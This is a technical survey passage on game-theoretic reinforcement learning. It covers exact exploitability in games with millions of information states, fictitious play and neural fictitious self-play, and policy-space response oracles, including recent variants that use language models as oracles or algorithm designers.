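### Exact exploitability in games with millions of information states

Researchers can avoid these uncertainties by choosing a game large enough to be interesting but small enough to solve for a best response. Until recently, few had the software to compute one. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, observe that most studies measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc, or relied on matches in larger ones. They consider tiny games a poor test of neural networks because a program meets the same few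 situations repeatedly and must learn precise probabilities for each, whereas in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen.

They wrote fast best-response calculations for five games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are classical and abrupt versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players do not see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another in the classical versions and loses her turn in the abrupt ones. The five games have 6 million to 27 million information states each, compared with 936 in Leduc.

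The program represents a policy by the probabilities of the player's own sequences of actions, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. It computes payoffs as needed instead of storing them, and divides the board games among processor threads by their 81 possible pairs of opening moves. Computing an exact best response on a 24-core processor takes 11 seconds in Liar's Dice, 27 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 47 in hidden Hex. These times are all shorter than the 150 seconds reported in the 2020 draft for training a responder in Leduc. OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

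Rudolph and colleagues used them to compare seven training methods. PPO, its relative PPG, and MMD are general policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards higher payoffs. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly train best responses to earlier policies. ESCHER is based on counterfactual regret minimization, and the seventh method is R-NaD.

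For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that a setting that had done well by luck would lose its advantage. The first stage took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750, each 10 million steps long. Together they used more than 345,000 processor hours.

The three general methods had the lowest exploitability and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases, while ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did poorly in three of the four board games, but some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in classical hidden Hex, where the first player has a pure policy that always wins. The second player in that game always loses to best play, so all her policies achieve the game's value, and exact exploitability does not distinguish a skilful second player from a random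 one.

Earlier studies mostly used PPO as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that it performed poorly partly because of its settings, especially the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards a policy for spreading probability across actions. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01.

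A policy that maximises its payoff plus α times its entropy plays each action with probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent that plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, q is 0 for rock, 0.1 for paper and −0.1 for scissors. With α = 0.01, the policy plays paper more than 99.9% of the time, and its exploitability is almost 1. With α = 0.2, it plays about 31% rock, 51% paper and 19% scissors, and its exploitability falls to about 0.2.

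In the five games, matches between the finished policies ranked them in much the same order as exploitability did, unlike the Goofspiel result. Fixed opponents can therefore be a reasonable way to compare policies in some games, but a tester without the exact exploitability figures could not tell which games those are.

Before they tuned the rival methods, Rudolph and colleagues expected the general methods to win, and two of the researchers had helped develop MMD. They published their code and all their tuning results so that others can check whether the rival methods got a fair chance. They also stress that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version each of NFSP and PSRO, and that preliminary experiments suggested all the methods would keep improving beyond 10 million steps.

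Yu and colleagues later obtained partly independent evidence from exact calculations in the abrupt versions of hidden tic-tac-toe and Hex. Even when PPO trained the best responses inside NFSP and PSRO, these methods often converged more slowly than NashPG. R-NaD's weakness in the larger games came mostly from its update rule. Replacing that rule with PPO, while keeping the overall design, made R-NaD much better in those games and closed most of its gap to NashPG, but made it worse in the smallest games.

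## Fictitious play and neural fictitious self-play

Repeatedly replacing a policy with a best response to it can produce a cycle in which the policy never becomes less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Each of these policies has an exploitability of 1.

### Why self-play can cycle

In self-play, a policy trains against its own current version. Iterated best response is the most abrupt form, replacing the whole policy at every step with a best response to the current one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016), this reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games without hidden information. The best last move in such a game depends only on the position, so once the policy has the right final moves, they stay right, and the earlier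 moves can settle in turn. In poker, the best action also depends on how often the opponent bluffs, which changes with the opponent's policy.

Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods in plain self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically, so taking smaller steps doesn't remove the problem. The versions that did well in their experiments also rewarded randomness in the policy and limited the size of each update.

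Averaging the policies in a cycle is not enough either. In the coin game, player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. If both start with heads and then play the best response to the other's last move, they cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. Each plays heads half the time, but in equilibrium each would play it 40% of the time. The two average policies have a NashConv of 0.5 however long the players continue.

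### Responding to the average

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each player counts the opponent's past moves, treats their frequencies as a mixed policy, and plays a best response to it. The training produces each player's average policy over all rounds. Brown had the players take turns updating, while in today's version they update at the same time. Berger (2005) used this difference to give a simple convergence proof for one class of games.

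The table shows two players who use the method in rock-paper-scissors and break ties between equally good moves in the order rock, paper, scissors. Their moves are always identical, so one record covers both. The third column shows the most that a single fixed move would have won against the whole record. Dividing it by the number of rounds gives the exploitability of the average policy.

| Rounds | Rock/paper/scissors so far | Best fixed move's total | Exploitability of the average | Latest move |
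|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/0/0 | 1 | 1 | Rock |
| 2 | 1/1/0 | 1 | 0.50 | Paper |
| 3 | 1/2/0 | 1 | 0.33 | Paper |
| 4 | 1/3/0 | 2 | 0.50 | Paper |
| 5 | 1/3/1 | 2 | 0.40 | Scissors |
| 9 | 1/3/5 | 2 | 0.22 | Scissors |
| 16 | 8/3/5 | 3 | 0.19 | Rock |
| 25 | 8/12/5 | 4 | 0.16 | Paper |
| 36 | 8/12/16 | 4 | 0.11 | Scissors |
| 900 | 280/300/320 | 20 | 0.02 | Scissors |

All three moves tie in the first round, and the tie-breaking rule makes both players choose rock. Paper is the best response after the first round and again after the second. After three rounds paper and scissors tie, and the rule picks paper, which briefly makes the average strategy worse. Both players then choose scissors for five rounds.

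The latest policy is always a single move, so its exploitability stays at 1. By round 900 the players have just chosen scissors 59 times in a row. The average policy improves because each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so a single run makes up a shrinking share of all the rounds played.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives exact counts for this sequence. At the end of every third run, after *t* rounds, the exploitability of the average is 2 / (3√t), so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Reaching 0.01 takes about 4,400 rounds, and 0.001 takes about 440,000.

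### Where fictitious play converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, so their NashConv goes to zero. Convergence also holds in potential games, where a single function gives any player's gain from switching strategies, as when all players share the same payoff. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that this can take exponentially long in the worst case.

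In other general-sum games, the averages may never converge. Lloyd Shapley gave an example in 1964, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner of a round gets 2 points, the loser gets 1, and both get 0 if they choose the same move.

If player 1 starts with rock and player 2 with scissors, player 2 soon does better by switching to paper. Player 1 then switches to scissors, player 2 to rock, and so on through the six combinations that have a winner. If players keep their current move when another is equally good, they spend 1, 3, 9, 24, 63 and 162 rounds on successive combinations. Each stay eventually lasts about two and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest always makes up around 60% of the record and the averages keep shifting toward it.

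Failing to converge does not hurt the players here. They never choose the same move, so they share 3 points every round. At the game's equilibrium, where each player chooses each move a third of the time, they would share an average of 2.

### How fast it converges

After *t* rounds, the NashConv of the average policies is the difference between two totals, divided by *t*. The first is the most player 1 could have earned by playing one fixed move against player 2's past moves. The second is the least player 1 would have earned with its own past moves if player 2 had played one fixed move throughout. When player 1 plays *i* and player 2 plays *j*, both totals change by u₁(i, j) as long as *i* and *j* remain the best responses. The difference then stays constant, so NashConv falls in proportion to 1/*t*.

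The difference can grow only when a best response changes, because the player notices the change one round late. An idealised continuous-time version has no delay, and its NashConv falls as 1/t. In rock-paper-scissors, *t* rounds contain about √t runs of the same move, and two out of every three switches add a point to the best fixed move's total, so NashConv falls as 1/√t. Convergence can be slower only if the players switch more often.

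Robinson's proof implies that NashConv is at most a constant times

t^(−1/(m+n−2))

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of moves available to the two players. In rock-paper-scissors the exponent is −1/4, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with the four times actually needed. With ten moves each, it takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/√t in every zero-sum game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the strong form of the conjecture, which allows any choice among tied best responses. In its counterexample, each player names one of *n* numbers, and player 2 loses one unit to player 1 if the numbers match. Repeatedly breaking ties unfavorably slows convergence to t^(−1/n). A 2021 proof shows that fictitious play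 converges at 1/√t in the same game if each player breaks ties in a fixed order, so the counterexample depends on how ties are broken.

Wang then found a game with ten moves per player in which NashConv falls only as t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the moves form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players cycle within one copy for a long time, then move to the next, and the links between the copies undo much of their progress. They play the tenth move only in the first round, to set the starting scores.

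Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to every whole number *k* ≥ 2 by constructing a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which NashConv falls as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. Halving NashConv takes 16 times as many rounds with 20 moves (k = 4), and 256 times as many with 76 moves (k = 8), so no single exponent works for all games. They developed the construction partly with ChatGPT and Gemini, and wrote a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

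Mathematicians built these games to make fictitious play converge slowly, and it may converge faster in ordinary games. When Daskalakis and Pan simulated it with random payoffs and random tie-breaking, the results suggested a rate of about 1/√t. It is still not known which properties of a game guarantee that rate.

### Averaging policies in sequential games

Brown's method needs a list of complete pure policies, which is enormous in a sequential game. A player with two actions at each of 100 information states has 2¹⁰⁰ pure policies, about 10³⁰. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) avoids the list by storing action probabilities at each information state. The full-width version, XFP, computes exact best responses by traversing the whole game tree, then updates the average at every information state.

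Averaging the policies is the difficult part. Suppose one Leduc policy raises with a queen 10% of the time and folds if the opponent raises again, while a second policy always raises with a queen and always calls the second raise. Their average should play like someone who tosses a coin before each hand to choose a policy and follows it throughout. With a queen, this player raises 55% of the time, with 5 percentage points coming from the first policy and 50 from the second. After a second raise, the player therefore calls 50/55, or 91%, of the time.

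Simply averaging the two policies' probabilities at that point would give 50%. This is wrong because it counts the first policy as heavily as the second in a situation that the first seldom reaches. The correct probability of action *a* at information state *s* is

( w₁ x₁(s) π₁(s, a) + w₂ x₂(s) π₂(s, a) ) / ( w₁ x₁(s) + w₂ x₂(s) )

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two policies, and x₁(s) and x₂(s) are the probabilities that each policy's own actions lead to *s*. Chance and the opponent's actions drop out because they affect both policies equally.

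Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of average in Leduc, running each five times for 400,000 rounds. The simple average gave noisy results, while every XFP run came much closer to equilibrium.

XFP still has to visit every state of the game in every round. Fictitious self-play (FSP), the second method in the same paper, replaces both calculations with learning from sampled games. It uses reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response, and supervised learning, which fits a model to recorded examples, to estimate the average policy. Earlier theory shows that fictitious play still converges with approximate best responses, as long as the errors shrink to zero over time.

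Each round of learning can also start from the previous best response. In round 100 the average policy changes by only 1%, so an exact best response to the old average falls short of the new best response by at most 1% of the range of possible payoffs. Whether a fixed amount of learning per round guarantees convergence remained an open question.

In ordinary Leduc, XFP clearly outperformed FSP in the same computing time. In a version with 60 cards, XFP learned more slowly, and in a game based on the last betting round of limit hold'em, FSP did much better. With an expert's estimate of the hands each player might hold, FSP reached a NashConv of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. FSP benefited from the estimate because it mostly sampled likely hands, whereas XFP did the same work for every hand.

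### Two networks and two memories

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which Heinrich and Silver introduced in 2016, uses a neural network for each of the two learning tasks. Each player has its own two networks and two memories.

The best-response network uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each action. It trains on a memory of recent situations, actions and rewards, which discards its oldest entries when full. The player usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

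The average-policy network learns to predict what the player's own best responses have done in each situation. Its memory must represent all of training equally, so it uses reservoir sampling. If the memory holds 2 million entries and 20 million have arrived, the next one has about a 10% chance of being stored, in which case it replaces a random entry. This gives every entry that has arrived the same chance of still being in the memory. Because the entries come from games the player has played, a best response that rarely reaches a situation contributes few examples of it. Sampling from play approximates the weighting that XFP has to compute.

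Ideally, both players would play their average policies, so that each could learn a best response to the other's. But then neither would produce examples of its own best responses for the second memory. In NFSP, each player therefore chooses its best-response policy with probability η before each game and its average policy otherwise. It adds examples to the second memory only when it plays the best-response policy. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1.

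The 90/10 mixture also serves as a rough forecast of the next average policies for an opponent to train against, because the average policy is always moving towards the latest best response. Earlier work had shown that such forecasts can stabilise fictitious play. Anticipatory fictitious play, a later variant described in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead adds the opponent's predicted next move to the record.

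### Results in poker

In Leduc, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about the same as XFP after 1,000 rounds. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 1 chip a game. Larger networks reached lower exploitability. Training diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a memory of only the most recent examples, and progress stalled when they set η to 0.5.

Heinrich and Silver compared NFSP with deep Q-networks (DQN), the method that had learned to play Atari games, by setting η to 1 so that the players always used their best-response networks. The resulting policy was highly exploitable, as expected of a policy that doesn't randomise. They also trained a second network to track DQN's average behaviour, but this did not approach equilibrium either. Like NFSP, DQN trains on a record of past games, so in principle it learns a best response to the opponent's past play.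 Heinrich and Silver attribute its failure to that record, whose games were highly correlated and covered only a narrow set of situations. NFSP's average policy changes slowly, which keeps its training data more stable.

In limit hold'em, NFSP learned from the raw cards and betting history, without grouping similar hands into buckets as other programs did. It lost to the three best programs of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 52 mbb/g to escabeche, 17 to SmooCT and 14 to Hyperborean, each plus or minus about 9. Heinrich and Silver call NFSP competitive with superhuman programs, since the top half of the entrants won up to 50 mbb/g from one another.

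These matches provide little evidence about exploitability, which they did not report for hold'em. The version they entered always took the average policy's most probable action. This removed the randomness that fictitious play is supposed to provide, but improved the result against SmooCT from about −50 to −20 mbb/g. Removing the randomness may well have made the program easier for a fitted opponent to beat.

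Walton and Lisy reproduced XFP's Leduc results with the OpenSpiel library's example settings. For NFSP, they used a larger network from a later study and searched over learning rates, exploration settings and how often to refresh the target values for Q-learning. Their NFSP results closely matched that study's, which were better than those OpenSpiel's developers had first published.

NFSP has done less well in comparisons with newer methods. It was usually more exploitable than the tuned policy-gradient methods in the five larger games that Rudolph and colleagues used. Yu and colleagues replaced its Q-learning with PPO, but this version still often performed worse than their own method.

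### The cost of many rounds

Every round of fictitious play requires a new best response from each player, and most of these add little. In the 900 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, each player changed moves only 29 times, so 870 of each player's 900 best responses were the same as the one before. This hardly matters when a best response takes microseconds to compute. But Timbers and colleagues' draft lists 150 seconds for training a responder in Leduc, and at that rate 1,000 rounds would take about 42 hours for each seat. NFSP avoids this by training one best-response network continuously, though its responses may lag behind the opponent.

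Heinrich and colleagues noted in 2015 that fictitious play would converge at the same order of speed as counterfactual regret minimization if Karlin's conjecture were true. The games of Wang and of Abernethy and colleagues are counterexamples, so this rate is not guaranteed in general.

Equal weighting also uses training games on opponents that the learner can already beat. If the first 100 of 1,000 policies are close to random, the learner still plays 10% of its games against them, although almost any sensible policy beats them. A strong new policy starts with a weight of only 0.1%. Policy-space response oracles, which generalise fictitious play, allow other weights, and the AlphaStar league matches learners more often with opponents they still struggle to beat.

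Giving recent policies more weight also has drawbacks. Heinrich and Silver tried this in XFP by moving the average a fixed fraction of the way towards each new best response. Larger fractions brought faster progress at first, but exploitability then levelled off at a higher value. In NFSP, a memory that favoured recent examples made the Leduc results noisier, though Heinrich and Silver chose such a memory for limit hold'em.

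## Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, so it can raise a useful policy's share only by adding that policy again. The double oracle method stores each policy once and recalculates the weights in every round. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend this method to games too large for exact best responses. In both names, "oracle" means a procedure that returns a best response to a given policy.

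### The double oracle method

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced double oracle for a robot crossing a building watched by hidden sensors. The robot's planner chooses a route to minimise the time the robot spends in view, and the adversary chooses where to put the sensors. Each side can find its best reply once it knows the other's choice, but listing every choice is impractical. Two sensors and 100 possible sites allow 4,950 placements, and there may be far more routes.

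Double oracle stores only some of a game's policies. Each player starts with a population of one policy. In every round, the algorithm tabulates the payoffs between all stored policies. This table is the meta-game, in which each player's move is to choose one of their stored policies. The algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, which gives each player a meta-strategy, a probability distribution over their stored policies. It then searches all the policies in the full game for each player's best response to the other's meta-strategy, and adds it to that player's population. If neither best response earns more than that player's meta-strategy, the meta-strategies are an equilibrium of the full game and the algorithm stops.

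If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, their populations stay identical:

| Round | Population | Meta-strategy | Best response | Responder wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Nothing better | 0 |

In round 2, paper gets all the weight because it beats rock and ties with itself. The method finishes after three best responses per player, whereas fictitious play still has an exploitability of 0.02 after 900.

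The population needs all three moves because the game's only equilibrium uses all of them. With just rock and paper, the least exploitable mix is one-third rock and two-thirds paper, and scissors still wins a third of a point per round against it on average. Double oracle therefore saves no computation in this game, since it ends up adding every move.

Solving a large game may require only a small share of its policies. In one of McMahan and colleagues' examples, the adversary could place a sensor at any of four sites, facing any of eight directions. The optimal strategy put 99% of its weight on four of these 32 placements. The researchers report that their algorithms solved the path-planning problem at least ten times faster than solving the full game directly.

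### From double oracle to PSRO

In a large game, a program can compute neither the payoff table nor the best responses exactly. Lanctot and colleagues, in their 2017 paper, estimate the payoffs by simulation and learn the responses by reinforcement learning. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Give each player one policy that acts uniformly at random.
2. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average payoffs in the meta-game.
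3. Compute a meta-strategy for each player from this table.
4. Train a new policy for each player. Before each practice game, draw the other players' policies from their meta-strategies and keep them fixed for that game.
5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2.

Step 3 can use any rule for choosing the weights, and some rules reproduce older methods. The last column lists the policies each rule adds in rock-paper-scissors with exact best responses, starting with rock.

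| Meta-strategy | Method | Sequence of policies |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on the newest policy | Iterated best response | Rock, paper, scissors, rock, and so on without end |
| Equal weight on every policy | Fictitious play | Rock, paper, paper, paper, scissors, and so on |
| Nash equilibrium of the meta-game | Double oracle | Rock, paper, scissors, then stop |

Putting all the weight on the policies still in training gives independent reinforcement learning, in which the players learn at the same time and each treats the others as part of the environment.

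The equilibrium rule may give some stored policies no weight. When the new policy is learned, it then never trains against them and learns nothing about situations that only they would produce. In games with several equilibria, the new policy may also adapt too closely to one of them.

Lanctot and colleagues therefore propose projected replicator dynamics, which keeps every policy in use. It starts from a rule in evolutionary game theory, which changes a policy's weight *x* at the rate

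x × (the policy's payoff − the average payoff)

so that successful policies gain weight. After each step, the program restores any weight that has fallen below a floor of γ divided by the number of policies. With γ = 0.4 and 20 policies, each policy keeps at least 2% of the practice games. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the field, describe later rules with the same purpose. One mixes the equilibrium with equal weights, while another stops the search for an equilibrium early.

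### Agents that overfit to their training partners

Two agents that learn together may develop habits that work only with each other. Lanctot and colleagues measured this in games on small grid maps, where an agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, hitting the other agent twice with a light beam scores a point and sends that agent back to a starting point. In gathering, the agents collect apples. In pathfind, each scores a point when both have reached their destinations.

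The researchers repeated the same training with different random seeds, so that each run produced a pair of agents. They then matched player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run for 100 games. If D is the average total reward of pairs that trained together, and O that of pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

(D − O) / D

They called the effect joint-policy correlation. They compared independent learners with a deep cognitive hierarchy (DCH), a parallel version of PSRO that trains a fixed number of policies, called levels, at once. Each level learns against a mixture that includes the levels below it. The table gives the published figures for independent learners and for DCH with ten levels.

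| Game and map | Independent: D | Independent: O | Loss | DCH: D | DCH: O | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | Below 0 |

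The losses reported for small3 do not match those calculated from the averages beside them, which are 61% and 13%. With either set of figures, the independent learners lost much of their reward in laser tag when they played with an unfamiliar partner, and lost more on larger maps, where each agent sees a smaller part of the map. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the other two games showed almost no loss because those games require little coordination.

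DCH nearly tripled the reward of unfamiliar pairs on small4, from 5.71 to 15.90, but DCH pairs that trained together scored less than independent learners on every map except small3. Most of the benefit on small4 came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested the top-level policy alone instead of the whole mixture. The loss rose to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, which they take as evidence that the mixture matters. But it fell to 11.8% on small4.

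An agent from another run never trained against the policy it meets, so it is not a fitted opponent. The measure also adds both players' rewards together. It therefore shows how much the agents relied on having trained together, but not how much an adversary could win from either of them.

### Results in Leduc poker

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and DCH with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in a harder version of Leduc, in which the agents also had to learn the rules. An agent that chose an illegal action received a reward of −14, and the program made a random legal move for it.

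NashConv fell faster at first with PSRO and DCH than with NFSP, but then levelled off, and NFSP finished lower. However, PSRO and DCH won more than NFSP against three fixed opponents: a random player, a policy from 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimization with a NashConv of 0.064, and a version of that policy that always takes the most probable action. Someone testing only against these opponents would have preferred the more exploitable policies.

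The researchers think NFSP did better on NashConv because it learns accurate probabilities for situations deep in the game, while PSRO and DCH randomise only over complete policies. They allowed at most 20 rounds, after which a PSRO player has about 20 weights to adjust, whereas Leduc has 936 information states. This explanation fits Rudolph and colleagues' board game results, where PSRO succeeded only in classical hidden Hex, a game in which the first player does not need to randomise.

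*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) addresses the problem by adding policies that can randomize their actions. In each round, a new policy trains against an opponent that is still learning a best response to the population and the new policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who added the uniform policy this way would not need separate policies for rock, paper and scissors.

### When to stop

NashConv within the meta-game is zero in every round of double oracle, because the meta-strategies are an equilibrium of that smaller game. So the program has to measure NashConv against all the policies in the full game. With exact best responses, this test takes almost no extra computation, because the program already computes the same responses to expand the populations. McMahan and colleagues used best responses to bound the value of the game, as Bowling and colleagues did in limit hold'em, which let them stop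 early with a known margin of error.

When responses are learned, a failed training run can look like convergence. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues cite the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for an outcome where a search with the available resources found no profitable deviation. Estimating payoffs by simulation adds a second source of error, because the meta-strategies depend on those estimates.

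Even an exact NashConv may rise from one round to the next. This matters because in large games researchers usually have to stop PSRO before it converges. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. These payoffs reproduce its figures: move B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and all other pairings tie.

| Round | Population | Double oracle plays | NashConv | Anytime version plays | NashConv |
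|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 2 | A | 2 |
| 2 | A, B | B | 4 | ⅔ A, ⅓ B | 4/3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | C | 0 | C | 0 |

In round 2, double oracle switches entirely to B, since B is the better move in a game that contains only A and B. C is not in that game, but it beats B by more than B beats A. In a version with nine moves, NashConv rose in every round but the last.

The anytime version solves a separate game for each player, in which that player may use only stored policies while the opponent may use any policy. The solution is the least exploitable mixture of the stored policies. Adding a policy cannot make this mixture more exploitable, because the player can always give the new policy zero probability, so NashConv never rises.

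However, the method needs each best response to be new. Against the mixture in round 2, B and C both win two-thirds of a point. If the program picked B, which is already in the population, it would get stuck with a NashConv of 4/3.

Solving these larger games exactly is also impractical when the responses are learned. Anytime PSRO instead trains one responder for each player and adjusts the meta-strategy as the responder improves. This approximation loses the guarantee, but NashConv rarely rose in the experiments. In a game with continuous actions, ordinary PSRO needed about 5 million practice games to return to the exploitability of its random starting policy, while Anytime PSRO's exploitability stayed lower than PSRO's throughout. In Leduc with neural networks, the two methods did about equally well, though Anytime PSRO improved more smoothly.

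### What PSRO costs

PSRO trains one new policy per player in every round, usually from scratch. In a Leduc experiment, *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) trained each policy on 10,000 practice games, so 100 rounds with two players required 2 million games.

Filling in the payoff table adds to the computation. With K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries, so 20 policies each means 400 entries for two players and 160,000 for four. If every player then adds one more policy, there are 41 new entries with two players and 34,481 with four. McAleer and colleagues played 3,000 games per entry in Leduc. At that rate, the 41 new entries take 123,000 games, more than the 100,000 they allowed for training a single response. They did not count these games in their reported totals.

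The number of rounds can also be enormous. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which two players each name a number. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers tie. In equilibrium, both players name the highest number allowed.

If both players start with 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any higher number would win only 1. In the next round, the equilibrium is 1 and the best response is 2. The players move up one number at a time, and NashConv stays at 4 until they reach the highest number. Choosing the highest number immediately would be a worse response, but it would end the search.

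The players enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The number of states in the game therefore grows linearly with the number of digits, while the number of policies doubles with each digit. With 20 digits there are about a million policies, and double oracle needs at least 350,000 rounds on average from random starting numbers. Each best response is unique, so a different tie-breaking rule would not prevent this.

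The results for simpler types of game rest on stronger assumptions. When both players can see the whole game state, Zhang and Sandholm assume that the program always breaks ties between best responses in the least helpful way. For zero-sum games written as a tree, as poker can be, they also assume the worst starting policies and the worst choice among the meta-game's equilibria. It is not known whether double oracle can be this slow in such games without these assumptions. The tree result fails if the program adds only responses that improve on the meta-strategy by some minimum amount.

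Zhang and Sandholm note that, in practice, double oracle tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. For variants designed for sequential games, the number of rounds is also guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the size of the game tree.

### Parallel training and shared experience

DCH saves time by training all levels at once, and it avoids the full payoff table by estimating the meta-strategies during play. Its storage grows with n²K² instead of Kⁿ. But *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) points out that DCH needs as many parallel workers as PSRO takes rounds. In randomly generated games, DCH rarely converged unless the researchers carefully reduced the learning rates over time.

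Pipeline PSRO also trains several policies in parallel, but it adjusts the hierarchy as training proceeds. The Pipeline PSRO paper reported state-of-the-art results in Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of about 10⁵⁰ nodes. Parallel training reduces wall-clock time but not the number of responses that PSRO has to train.

*Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removes the separate simulations for the payoff table by evaluating the stored policies while the new response trains. In Leduc poker and the smaller Kuhn poker, the paper reports similar exploitability to earlier PSRO methods with one-fiftieth of the running time and one-tenth of the data.

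Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek's method, joint experience best response, uses the same practice games to train every player's response. The players follow their current meta-strategies while the program records all their actions and rewards, then computes each player's response from this shared record. With n players, this cuts the number of practice games for training responses by a factor of n.

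The simplest version worked well in Kuhn poker but stalled at a higher NashConv in Leduc. A best response may need actions that the current meta-strategy never takes, and the record then contains no evidence of their results. For example, if no stored Leduc policy ever raises with a jack, the program cannot learn whether that bluff would work.

The most successful remedy had each player follow its meta-strategy half the time and the response it was training the other half. This reached nearly the same NashConv as PSRO while using half as many practice games. Training separate responses in every tenth round closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million games, compared with 2 million for PSRO. Random exploration helped less, and it did harm when players explored more than 40% of the time.

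The researchers also prove that exploration adds at most 2Rδ to the error of the final equilibrium, where R is the range of possible payoffs and δ is the share of exploration. The best-performing setting was δ = 0.5, where this bound equals the entire payoff range and is therefore uninformative. The evidence for the method comes from the experiments, each averaged over three random seeds. In three continuous games, the same remedy roughly matched PSRO on an approximate NashConv. To estimate it, the researchers trained three responders per player with twice the usual budget and kept the best. The reported savings cover only training, because the program still has to fill in the payoff table.

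### Language models as oracles and designers

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model replaces reinforcement learning in step 4. Each policy is a program, such as a Python function that takes an observation and returns an action. The prompt contains the rules of the game, the required function format, the source code of the opponents' policies or a summary of their behaviour, and a request for a best response.

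This kind of oracle can look for an opponent's weakness by reading its code, without encountering it in practice games. People can also read the resulting policies. But the language model's program is not guaranteed to be a best response, so failing to find an improvement is as weak a reason to stop as a failed training run. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which applies PSRO to problem-solving rules discovered by language models, likewise uses oracles that aim for strong responses but need not find provably optimal ones.

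*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to redesign step 3. The system, AlphaEvolve, keeps a collection of programs that compute meta-strategies. It repeatedly picks a successful one, prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to modify the code to reduce exploitability, and tests the new version on four small games. The programs can use one rule to choose training opponents and another to choose the final mixture, while standard PSRO usually uses the same rule for both.

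The resulting algorithm, SHOR-PSRO, was competitive with the best human-designed methods across 18 games, 14 of which were not used in the search. AlphaEvolve tended to add complicated features suited to the four training games. A version of SHOR-PSRO reduced to its core did better on new games than the full algorithm.

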